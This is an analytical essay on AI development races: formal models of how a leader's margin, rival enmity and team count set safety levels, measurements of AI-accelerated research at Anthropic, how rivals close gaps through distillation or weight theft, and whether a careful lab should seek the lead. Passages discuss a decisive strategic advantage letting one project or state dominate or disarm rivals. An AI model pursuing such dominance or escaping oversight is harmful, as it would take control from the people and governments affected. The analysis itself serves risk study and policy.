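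Suppose Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2, which is no better for it than the half of 0.4 it gets if the leader wins. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which beats half of 0.6, and the leader would lose to a less careful team. The runner-up's enmity therefore limits how safe the leader can be, and the leader can't raise that limit by being friendlier itself.

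An analyst can calculate Δ from estimates in months. Suppose complete precautions would delay a project by 12 months compared with none, and the leader is three months ahead. Then Δ is 3/12, or 0.25. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Reducing the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50 percent.

If safety research makes precautions quicker, cutting the delay from 12 months to six, Δ doubles to 0.5. The risk falls to 50 percent with enmity 1 and to zero with enmity 0.5. In this model, doubling the lead from three months to six would have the same effect.

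Extra teams also do harm by making leads smaller. The average margin between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1). When μ is 2, that is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. With the same μ and an enmity of 1, the winner can take complete precautions in a quarter of two-team races but only about 3 percent of five-team races.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

The teams in the model differ in skill but have the same values, so none cares more about safety than the others. The model can therefore show how much an ordinary competitor gains from a lead, but not how a careful project compares with a careless one or whether adding a careful team lowers the risk.

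In the model, disaster is equally bad for every team, and harm to anyone outside the race doesn't count. The teams also race to a single finish line and choose one safety level for the whole race, whereas real developers release one system after another and can become more careful as they see what the systems do.

The teams can't negotiate, although they have good reason to. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 extension of the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 and public capabilities, that payoff is 0.29. It would be 0.5 if both teams took complete precautions.

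The model also assumes that a project without precautions always ends in disaster. Suppose instead that such a project ends in disaster only 30 percent of the time, and that the leader is again three months ahead with 12 months of possible precautions. The runner-up is now much more willing to skip precautions, because winning without them usually turns out well. The leader can safely use only its three-month lead for precautions. This is a quarter of the possible precautions, and it reduces the risk from 30 percent to 22.5 percent. The result is the same whether the runner-up's enmity is 1 or 0.5. The claim that a leader can take precautions for the length of its lead therefore depends less on this assumption than the claim that lower enmity lets it take more.

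### Whether the team behind becomes more dangerous

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states, either of which can deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state usually waits, and a gap between the two is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it may deploy despite the risk while it can still win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

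This is a problem for the idea that a lead allows more caution. The leader may use its extra time well while a frustrated rival with a slightly weaker system does something reckless. A lead is safest when the team behind either can't do much damage or doesn't much mind losing.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In an example with invented numbers, a state chooses a weaker version of a system with a 5 percent risk of disaster over a powerful version with a 22 percent risk. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 15 percent, the state may switch to it, tripling the risk it runs. The same mechanism leads people to drive faster in safer cars. The increase is temporary, since further safety improvements reduce the risk again once the state has switched.

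There is a little experimental evidence about people who fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

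The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, players chose unsafe moves more often after a rival had done so, and tended to choose them less often when ahead. The effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The response to a rival's unsafe move was much more robust.

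So the experiment is weak evidence that leaders relax, and rather better evidence that carelessness spreads. But the players risked only their own winnings, and the directors of an AI company may behave differently when a disaster would affect everyone.

### When it helps to know where rivals stand

The conclusion that information is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two states, so that a better score makes winning more likely but not certain. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model again gives the formula s = Δ/e.

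More decisive races, where luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. When luck plays a large role, the first effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private information.

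In one of their examples, the effect of openness reverses when m is 6. At that value, a state with a score advantage of 0.1, a tenth of the score it would give up by taking complete precautions, wins about 65 percent of the time. Openness reduces the risk if luck matters more than this and increases it if luck matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, since neither can protect itself through its own caution alone.

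Openness looks better still when rivals can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If firms learn this very slowly, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The firms also race to disaster in every equilibrium when each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

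At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can break an agreement to stop that would have held under slower detection, because it may tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart, and each firm's internal progress may stay hidden until it deploys a system. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain the longer progress stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator inside each firm could reveal progress sooner.

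These results are consistent with the 2013 calculation, in which teams choose only once and so can use information about a rival only to compete. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to check whether the rival is keeping its side of a bargain. An official who wants more openness should therefore ask whether the developers have made such a bargain.

### Whether fear of disaster slows the race

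Many people expect developers to hold back once the danger is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows when profit-seeking firms would hold back. In its model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and firms risk disaster only when their AI is ahead of that research.

Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 60 percent and lowers its rival's by 40 percent, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by half the difference between 60 and 40, or 10 points a year. They will therefore race if the yearly hazard of disaster is below 10 percent. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 60 points, or 30 points a year, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above 30 percent.

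Between 10 and 30 percent, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. The growth figures are made up, and the calculation treats the hazard as constant whenever the AI is ahead of safety, but it shows how much danger firms may accept if they care only about profits.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a gloomier conclusion. Suppose powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster no matter who deploys it. A developer then has a 90 percent chance of getting the winner's prize if it goes first, or the loser's prize if it waits. The chance of disaster is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison, however terrible the disaster is, and the developer goes first.

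The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses can reduce the risk because safety research catches up. Tan's example assumes that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so restraint doesn't reduce the risk. People who want a developer to slow down will therefore persuade it more effectively by showing that its restraint would lower the total risk than by describing how bad a disaster would be.

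Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the number of firms matters. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

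### What rules and shared prizes can change

Regulation doesn't always help in these models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff. Let v be how many times faster a developer moves if it ignores safety, and p the chance that it then suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Two thresholds matter in a short race for a large prize.

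If all developers ignore safety, they move v times as fast but keep their gains with probability 1 − p. As a group, they would do better by being careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently if p is above 1 − 1/v.

An individual developer faces a different calculation. If one developer is careful and the other is careless, the careless one takes the whole prize. If both are careful or both are careless, they share it. Copying therefore favors carelessness until p rises above 1 − 1/(3v).

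If v is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if they were all careful, but they drift toward carelessness, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, they are careful without it. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do more harm than good, but only because they count only the developers' welfare. If a disaster could kill people who never joined the race, a regulator would have good reason to step in well below 33 percent. Careful developers also do much better in a long race, where steady income along the way counts for more than the final prize.

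Another approach is to make losing less painful. A windfall clause is a promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. Suppose two teams with enmity 1 agree that the winner will give a third of its prize to the loser. The loser then gets half as much as the winner keeps, so both teams behave as though their enmity were 0.5. In the 2013 model with μ = 2 and public capabilities, this cuts the risk from 42 percent to 23 percent, provided that everyone believes the winner will pay. Tan recommends both sharing the prize and making whoever deploys a dangerous system liable for the harm. Liability can deter a developer only if the developer expects someone to survive to collect damages.

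The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a common rule could achieve. It models three labs moving from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when the labs race. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capabilities research, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent.

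Only the 69 months and the 4 percent are findings from the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The findings rely heavily on the assumption that each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of the danger at every later stage. If safety research runs out of useful ideas after two years, a delay of more than four years reduces the danger much less.

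Gan found that restraint by one lab achieves far less than a rule that binds all three, because the other two slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm that can convince its rivals it will go slowly, but in their model, too, the benefit comes from how the rivals respond.

In Gan's model, labs slow all the way to the coordinated pace if each immediately publishes every advance in capability, because none of them can then get ahead. In the 2013 model, teams that know they are equally able take no precautions, because they can still get ahead by cutting corners. Real open-source releases come late and leave things out, so they may shrink the leader's margin without ending the race.

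### What an analyst should measure

To apply any of these models to a real race, an analyst needs estimates of a few quantities:

- **The lead and the cost of precautions.** Ask how many months the runner-up needs to match the leader's best internal system, and how many months a full set of precautions would add. The ratio gives Δ.
- **The runner-up's enmity.** Ask the people who run the second-placed project how large a risk of disaster they would accept to win, if a rival would otherwise succeed safely. An answer of 40 percent means e is 0.4. They may not answer honestly, so compare what they say with what they have given up for safety in the past.
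- **The number of serious contenders.** Leave out teams that could not win even with no precautions at all.
- **The role of luck.** Check how often the team that seemed ahead six months before an important advance was the one that made it.
- **Visibility.** Find out how long a developer could speed up before its rivals noticed.
- **The danger from losing teams.** Work out whether a project in second or third place could cause a disaster by itself.
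- **The value of delay.** Estimate how much of the danger another month of safety research would remove, and whether that amount is shrinking.

Even good estimates will leave a wide range of possible risks. Suppose the lead is between two and four months, precautions take between eight and 16 months, and enmity is between 0.5 and 1. The formula s = Δ/e then gives a risk anywhere from zero to almost 88 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful as a forecast.

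The calculation is more useful for comparing options. Starting from a three-month lead and 12 months of precautions, a fourth month of lead raises Δ from a quarter to a third. Completing the same precautions in nine months does the same. A funder can therefore compare the cost of extending the lead by one month with the cost of making the precautions three months quicker. Quicker precautions help whichever team turns out to be ahead, while rivals may respond to a longer lead by speeding up.

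## How to estimate what a lead is worth when AI builds AI

A one-month lead gives a project a month for precautions only while its rivals keep to their old pace. Once AI systems do much of the research, one month may bring as much progress as a year used to. A short lead could then become overwhelming, or rivals could close it before the leader can use it. The outcome depends mainly on which projects can do this faster research and how quickly one project's advances reach the others.

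### Why a few months might be decisive

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that a modest edge in weapons such as drones doesn't upset the balance between leading powers, because a country that lags slightly can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion could be different because it would speed up the development of every other technology. A state with sole access to advanced AI for a few months might use it to accelerate its research. Rivals only a few months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let a state safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

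They compared this with the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps ranged from three to eight years, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it.

The dates are good evidence that states can be years apart in a technology they badly want, but weaker evidence that a lead is decisive, because the United States had a four-year monopoly and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Shulman and Armstrong answered that keeping the nuclear monopoly would have taken far more money and lives than keeping a monopoly on AI after a large speed-up in research. But for a six-month lead to contain four years of ordinary progress, research would have to run eight times as fast as normal, and for a three-month lead, 16 times as fast.

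In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to dominate the world completely. He thought the chance of this depended on how long the takeoff, AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, lasts compared with the gap between projects. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the next project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen, and the measurements from 2026 suggest that this is the case to plan for.

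### Calendar leads and capability leads

A calendar lead is the time rivals need to match the leading project's current capabilities. A capability lead is how much more the leader's systems can do than its rivals' systems. People often treat the two as the same thing, which works only while the pace of research stays constant.

Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 on some scale, its rival's best system scores 94, and each gains one point a month. The leader is six points, or six months, ahead. The table shows their positions six months later under four assumptions about who doubles their speed.

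| Who doubles their speed | Leader's score | Rival's score | Capability lead | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 6 months |
| Both, starting on the same day | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 3 months |
| Each, once its own system reaches 100 | 112 | 100 | 12 points | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 112 | 100 | 12 points | 12 months |

If a supplier starts selling better research tools to everyone, both projects might double their speed on the same day. The leader stays six points ahead, but the time the rival needs to cover those six points halves to three months. If each project's speed-up depends on its own best system instead, the leader works at double speed for six months before the rival does. The rival stays six months behind, but the leader's capability lead doubles to 12 points.

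After six months, the scores in the last two rows are identical, so an analyst can't tell from them whether the leader will keep widening its lead or the rival is about to speed up as well.

A project that wants to pause and test its system needs a lead in calendar time, because that determines how long it can stop before a rival catches up. In the race model's formula, s = Δ/e, halving the calendar lead halves the leader's safety unless precautions also become quicker. A government that fears a rival's weapons has more reason to watch the capability lead. A company's capability lead can grow without giving it any more time to check its systems.

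The same lead in months can mean a much larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a developer with a lead of six to 12 months has models that can complete tasks about three to eight times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling took only two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight to 64 times as long.

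### Whether advances stay with the project that makes them

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a blog debate from late 2008 about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

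Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

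He also listed what makes competitors more or less equal. The leader pulls further ahead when early wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Competitors stay closer together when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they need each other's products. Hanson thought leaks explained why farming and industry had produced less unequal results than the origin of life, after which one form of life seems to have eliminated every other.

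Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from early wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better computer mouse makes its inventor slightly quicker, whereas a better AI researcher can start work on its successor at once. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AI systems would accumulate advantages more than human teams do.

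A simple formula, which is an illustration and comes from neither of them, helps to show what they disagreed about:

G = (v − u)/d

The leader gains v points a month. The rival gains u points a month from its own research and also copies a fraction d of the gap. The gap grows until copying offsets the difference in speed, then settles at G. If v is 2, u is 1 and d is 10 percent, G is 10 points, or five months of the leader's progress. If the leader speeds up to 10 points a month, G rises to 90 points, or nine months of its progress. However fast the leader goes, a rival that copies a tenth of the gap each month ends up less than ten months behind.

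The rival can therefore stay only a short time behind the leader while falling far behind in capability, as Shulman and Armstrong feared. If the rival can't copy anything, the gap never levels off. Hanson in effect expected d to stay large, while Yudkowsky expected v to become enormous and d to fall close to zero. The formula assumes constant speeds, but copying may get harder as systems advance.

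### How much one company has sped up

The best evidence on v comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with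 a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. AI systems working on their own still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

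Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic believes a good part of its lead could leak.

Published estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices of analysis, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise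 kept the same pace. Unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

Anthropic's public wording was also less informative than its internal figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

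A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. AI has not made training compute grow faster, so better algorithms must supply the whole increase. If they normally supply half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range from two to three times.
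2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labor has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore puts the necessary increase in labor at about ten times.

Anthropic employees informally report about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. Cotra stresses that a tenfold increase in labor is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which no amount of hiring could do. The equal weighting of labor and experiments is an assumption, and a different weighting would change the result a good deal.

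The calculation also explains why a huge advantage in AI labor has a limited effect on a lead. Ten times the labor gives only about twice the progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. This limit may weaken. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

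METR measured only one company, so its estimate can't show that Anthropic's lead has grown. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents. If OpenAI has sped up just as much, the two companies may be in the second row of the table, where the capability lead is the same but the lead in time is half as long. Public trends suggest that Anthropic is improving somewhat faster. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests, while OpenAI was gaining about 14. But Anthropic's figure falls to 18 if one model, Claude Mythos Preview, is excluded.

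### How far behind the rivals are

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of these companies and can see models that outsiders can't, but he also has reasons to stress how close the race is.

Independent measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models mostly agree with him. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, compares the dates when Chinese and US models reached the same score. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The analyst scaling01 studied Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July.

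| Models | Measure | Months behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Epoch index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | Government tests | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 (scaling01) | Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The two figures for Kimi K3 differ because the Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where the model is strong. Results can depend even more on which skill is tested. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent. But Kimi K3 matched the best US model in scaling01's comparison of how well models write fast code for AI chips.

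The hacking score matters most to an official worried about cyberattacks, but chip code matters more for self-improvement, because faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. An analyst should measure the gap separately for skills that speed up AI research, since a rival that trails badly overall could still be close in the skills it needs to catch up.

The figures in the table are backward gaps, meaning how long ago the leader had what the rival has now. A calendar lead is a forward gap, the time until the rival will have what the leader has now. The two are equal while both projects move at the same steady pace, but the forward gap is longer when the leader has sped up and the rival hasn't. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a backward gap of about five months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and scaling01 projected that Moonshot would not match it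 until late December, which is a forward gap of about 8.6 months.

In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model took 93 days to match one US company's model. It still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer can catch up with a particular model quickly and still be well behind the models that have replaced it.

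A comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones shows how a lead can grow faster in capability than in time. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three months in their group's October 2025 estimate. The average capability gap was 8 points on the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a four-month gap would be less than 5 points. A gap of 8 points in four months implies a pace of about 24 points a year. This calculation is rough because companies release models irregularly, but it fits a pattern in which the capability gap grows while the gap in months stays fairly stable.

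Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. If rivals use their own new models internally for less time before release, the true gap is longer than the public one.

Even the longest of these gaps is short for a project that wants to use its lead for safety work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Someone who thinks one more year of safety work would be enough can value the same lead much more highly.

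### How rivals catch up

Distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, is the cheapest way to copy a leader. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such attempts to Chinese developers. Nobody outside those companies knows how much it helps them. In July 2026 scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but so could training specifically for popular tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading. scaling01 also singled out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which makes the trend look stronger.

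A crackdown might provide a better test. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, problems with domestic chips and new barriers to distillation. Because all three are happening together, it will be hard to tell which one caused any slowdown. In the formula, halving the copying rate from 10 to 5 percent a month doubles the eventual gap from 10 points to 20, but the gap would take many months to grow that large.

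A leader can prevent distillation of its best model by not releasing it, but it gives up the revenue and the model can still be stolen. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, gets everything it can do on the day of the theft. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that blocking distillation makes security more important, because rivals who can't copy a model from its outputs have more reason to steal it.

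A project can easily compare the time better security takes with the value of its lead. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and six weeks of work would reliably prevent it. If the project does the work, it keeps a lead of 4.5 months. If it skips the work, it keeps all six months or loses them all to theft. Doing the work leaves it with a longer lead on average if the chance of theft is above 25 percent.

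Staff can legally carry ideas from one company to another. Britain's part in the Manhattan Project gave it people who already knew how to approach building an atomic bomb. Amodei worked at Google and then at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. A departing researcher can explain which methods worked and, often more usefully, which ones failed, but can't take the company's computers. As AI systems do more of the research, departing staff may know a smaller share of what the company has learned, while its models contain more of it. Theft of the models would then threaten the lead more than resignations would.

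A rival that copies everything still needs computing power to use it. On Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, a rival with equally good human researchers and a quarter of the leader's computing power finds better algorithms at half the leader's speed (the square root of a quarter). If AI systems do all the labor, that labor requires chips too, so the rival can run only a quarter as many AI researchers and a quarter as many experiments, and its speed falls to a quarter of the leader's. Additional AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so the real difference is probably smaller. But automation should still make limits on computing power more effective at preserving a lead, even when models and ideas leak.

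### Signs that a lead is growing or shrinking

Since one comparison of scores can't separate a temporary lead from a lasting one, an analyst should repeat several measurements every few months.

| What to measure | Sign of a growing lead | Sign of a shrinking lead |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward gaps | The forward gap is longer, and the difference is increasing | The forward gap is shorter |
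| Research speed inside each developer | Only the leader is speeding up | Rivals are speeding up at least as much |
| Skills that speed up AI research | Rivals catch up only on other skills | Rivals catch up on these first |
| Rivals' progress after the leader blocks copying | It slows within a few months | It continues as before |
| Computing power available for research | The leader's share is rising | The leader's share is falling |
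| Security and staff | The leader keeps its weights and its senior researchers | Someone steals the weights, or key people join rivals |

A leader that stops releasing its best models will appear to lose ground in public rankings just as its internal research accelerates. Rivals may seem to catch up because the rankings compare them with its old products. Outside evaluators could correct for this if they had access to several developers. With access to only one, as METR had at Anthropic, they can learn how fast that company is moving but not whether its lead is growing.

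Until someone makes those comparisons, the prudent assumption depends on the decision. A developer that plans to use a four-month lead for testing should check whether the plan still works with two months, since the lead could shrink if everyone speeds up together. An official who worries that one company could gain too much power should assume instead that the lead will stay at four months and come to equal eight months of progress at the old pace.

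## How to decide whether a careful project should try to lead

A careful project has to join the race to get a lead, and its rivals will respond when it does. The 2013 race model can't show whether the lead is worth the rivals' response, because all its teams have the same values. Anyone thinking of founding, funding or joining such a project has to compare how the race would go with it and without it.

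### What a careful project can do from the front

The most obvious benefit of leading is extra time for safety work. A project with a three-month lead can use it for tests and repairs and still be first. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Against SURA* (2026), defends seeking such a lead as a backup plan. He would prefer a global pause on AI development. If no pause comes, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts. He calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can stop the race.

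Anthropic gave a different reason in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will probably need large models to prove it. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

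These are good reasons to have access to strong models, but weaker reasons to be first. Models that anyone can download now trail the best closed ones by about four months, so an outside researcher can study a system not far behind the leader's. She can't see how the leader trains its models, and she will miss problems that first appear in the newest ones. An evaluator working inside the leading company could see both without building a competitor.

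A leading company can also recruit more easily, and officials are more likely to listen to it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

In a policy document quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is true if the careful project is in fact more careful than its rivals and they would go ahead regardless. Most of the disagreement is about whether those two conditions hold.

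### What another competitor costs

As in the 2013 model, an extra team can leave the leader less time for precautions. The first rival can do the most damage, because a project with no rivals can take every precaution it wants.

A frontier project also needs a great deal of money. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015, but Fortune (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, which is less than a seventh of that sum in total. Musk told the company that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donors rarely give that much, so a careful project has to find investors and customers. It then loses some of the money it needs to stay in the lead every month it holds back a product.

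OpenAI later restructured as a for-profit company. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the restructuring to the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions and shows that the 2024 text was a single sentence that didn't mention safety. A mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves, but it shows what the company wants to promise.

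A careful competitor can also give others an excuse not to slow down. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with each other, had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

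People who believe they are careful may also feel justified in doing things they would otherwise avoid. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it justify pursuing its business aggressively and even challenging the US government. And a careful project that wins will hold whatever power the winner gets. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objects to letting him decide the pace while his company is winning the race and preparing to go public.

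### A test for entry

A simple illustrative test, not taken from any of these companies or their critics, combines both sides' arguments. Let r be the chance that the race ends in disaster if the careful project stays out. If the project enters, it wins with probability p, and its own AI then causes a disaster with probability c. If a rival wins, the chance of disaster is r', which may differ from r because the rivals have responded to the newcomer.

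1. Without the newcomer, the total risk is r.
2. With the newcomer, the total risk is pc + (1 − p)r'.
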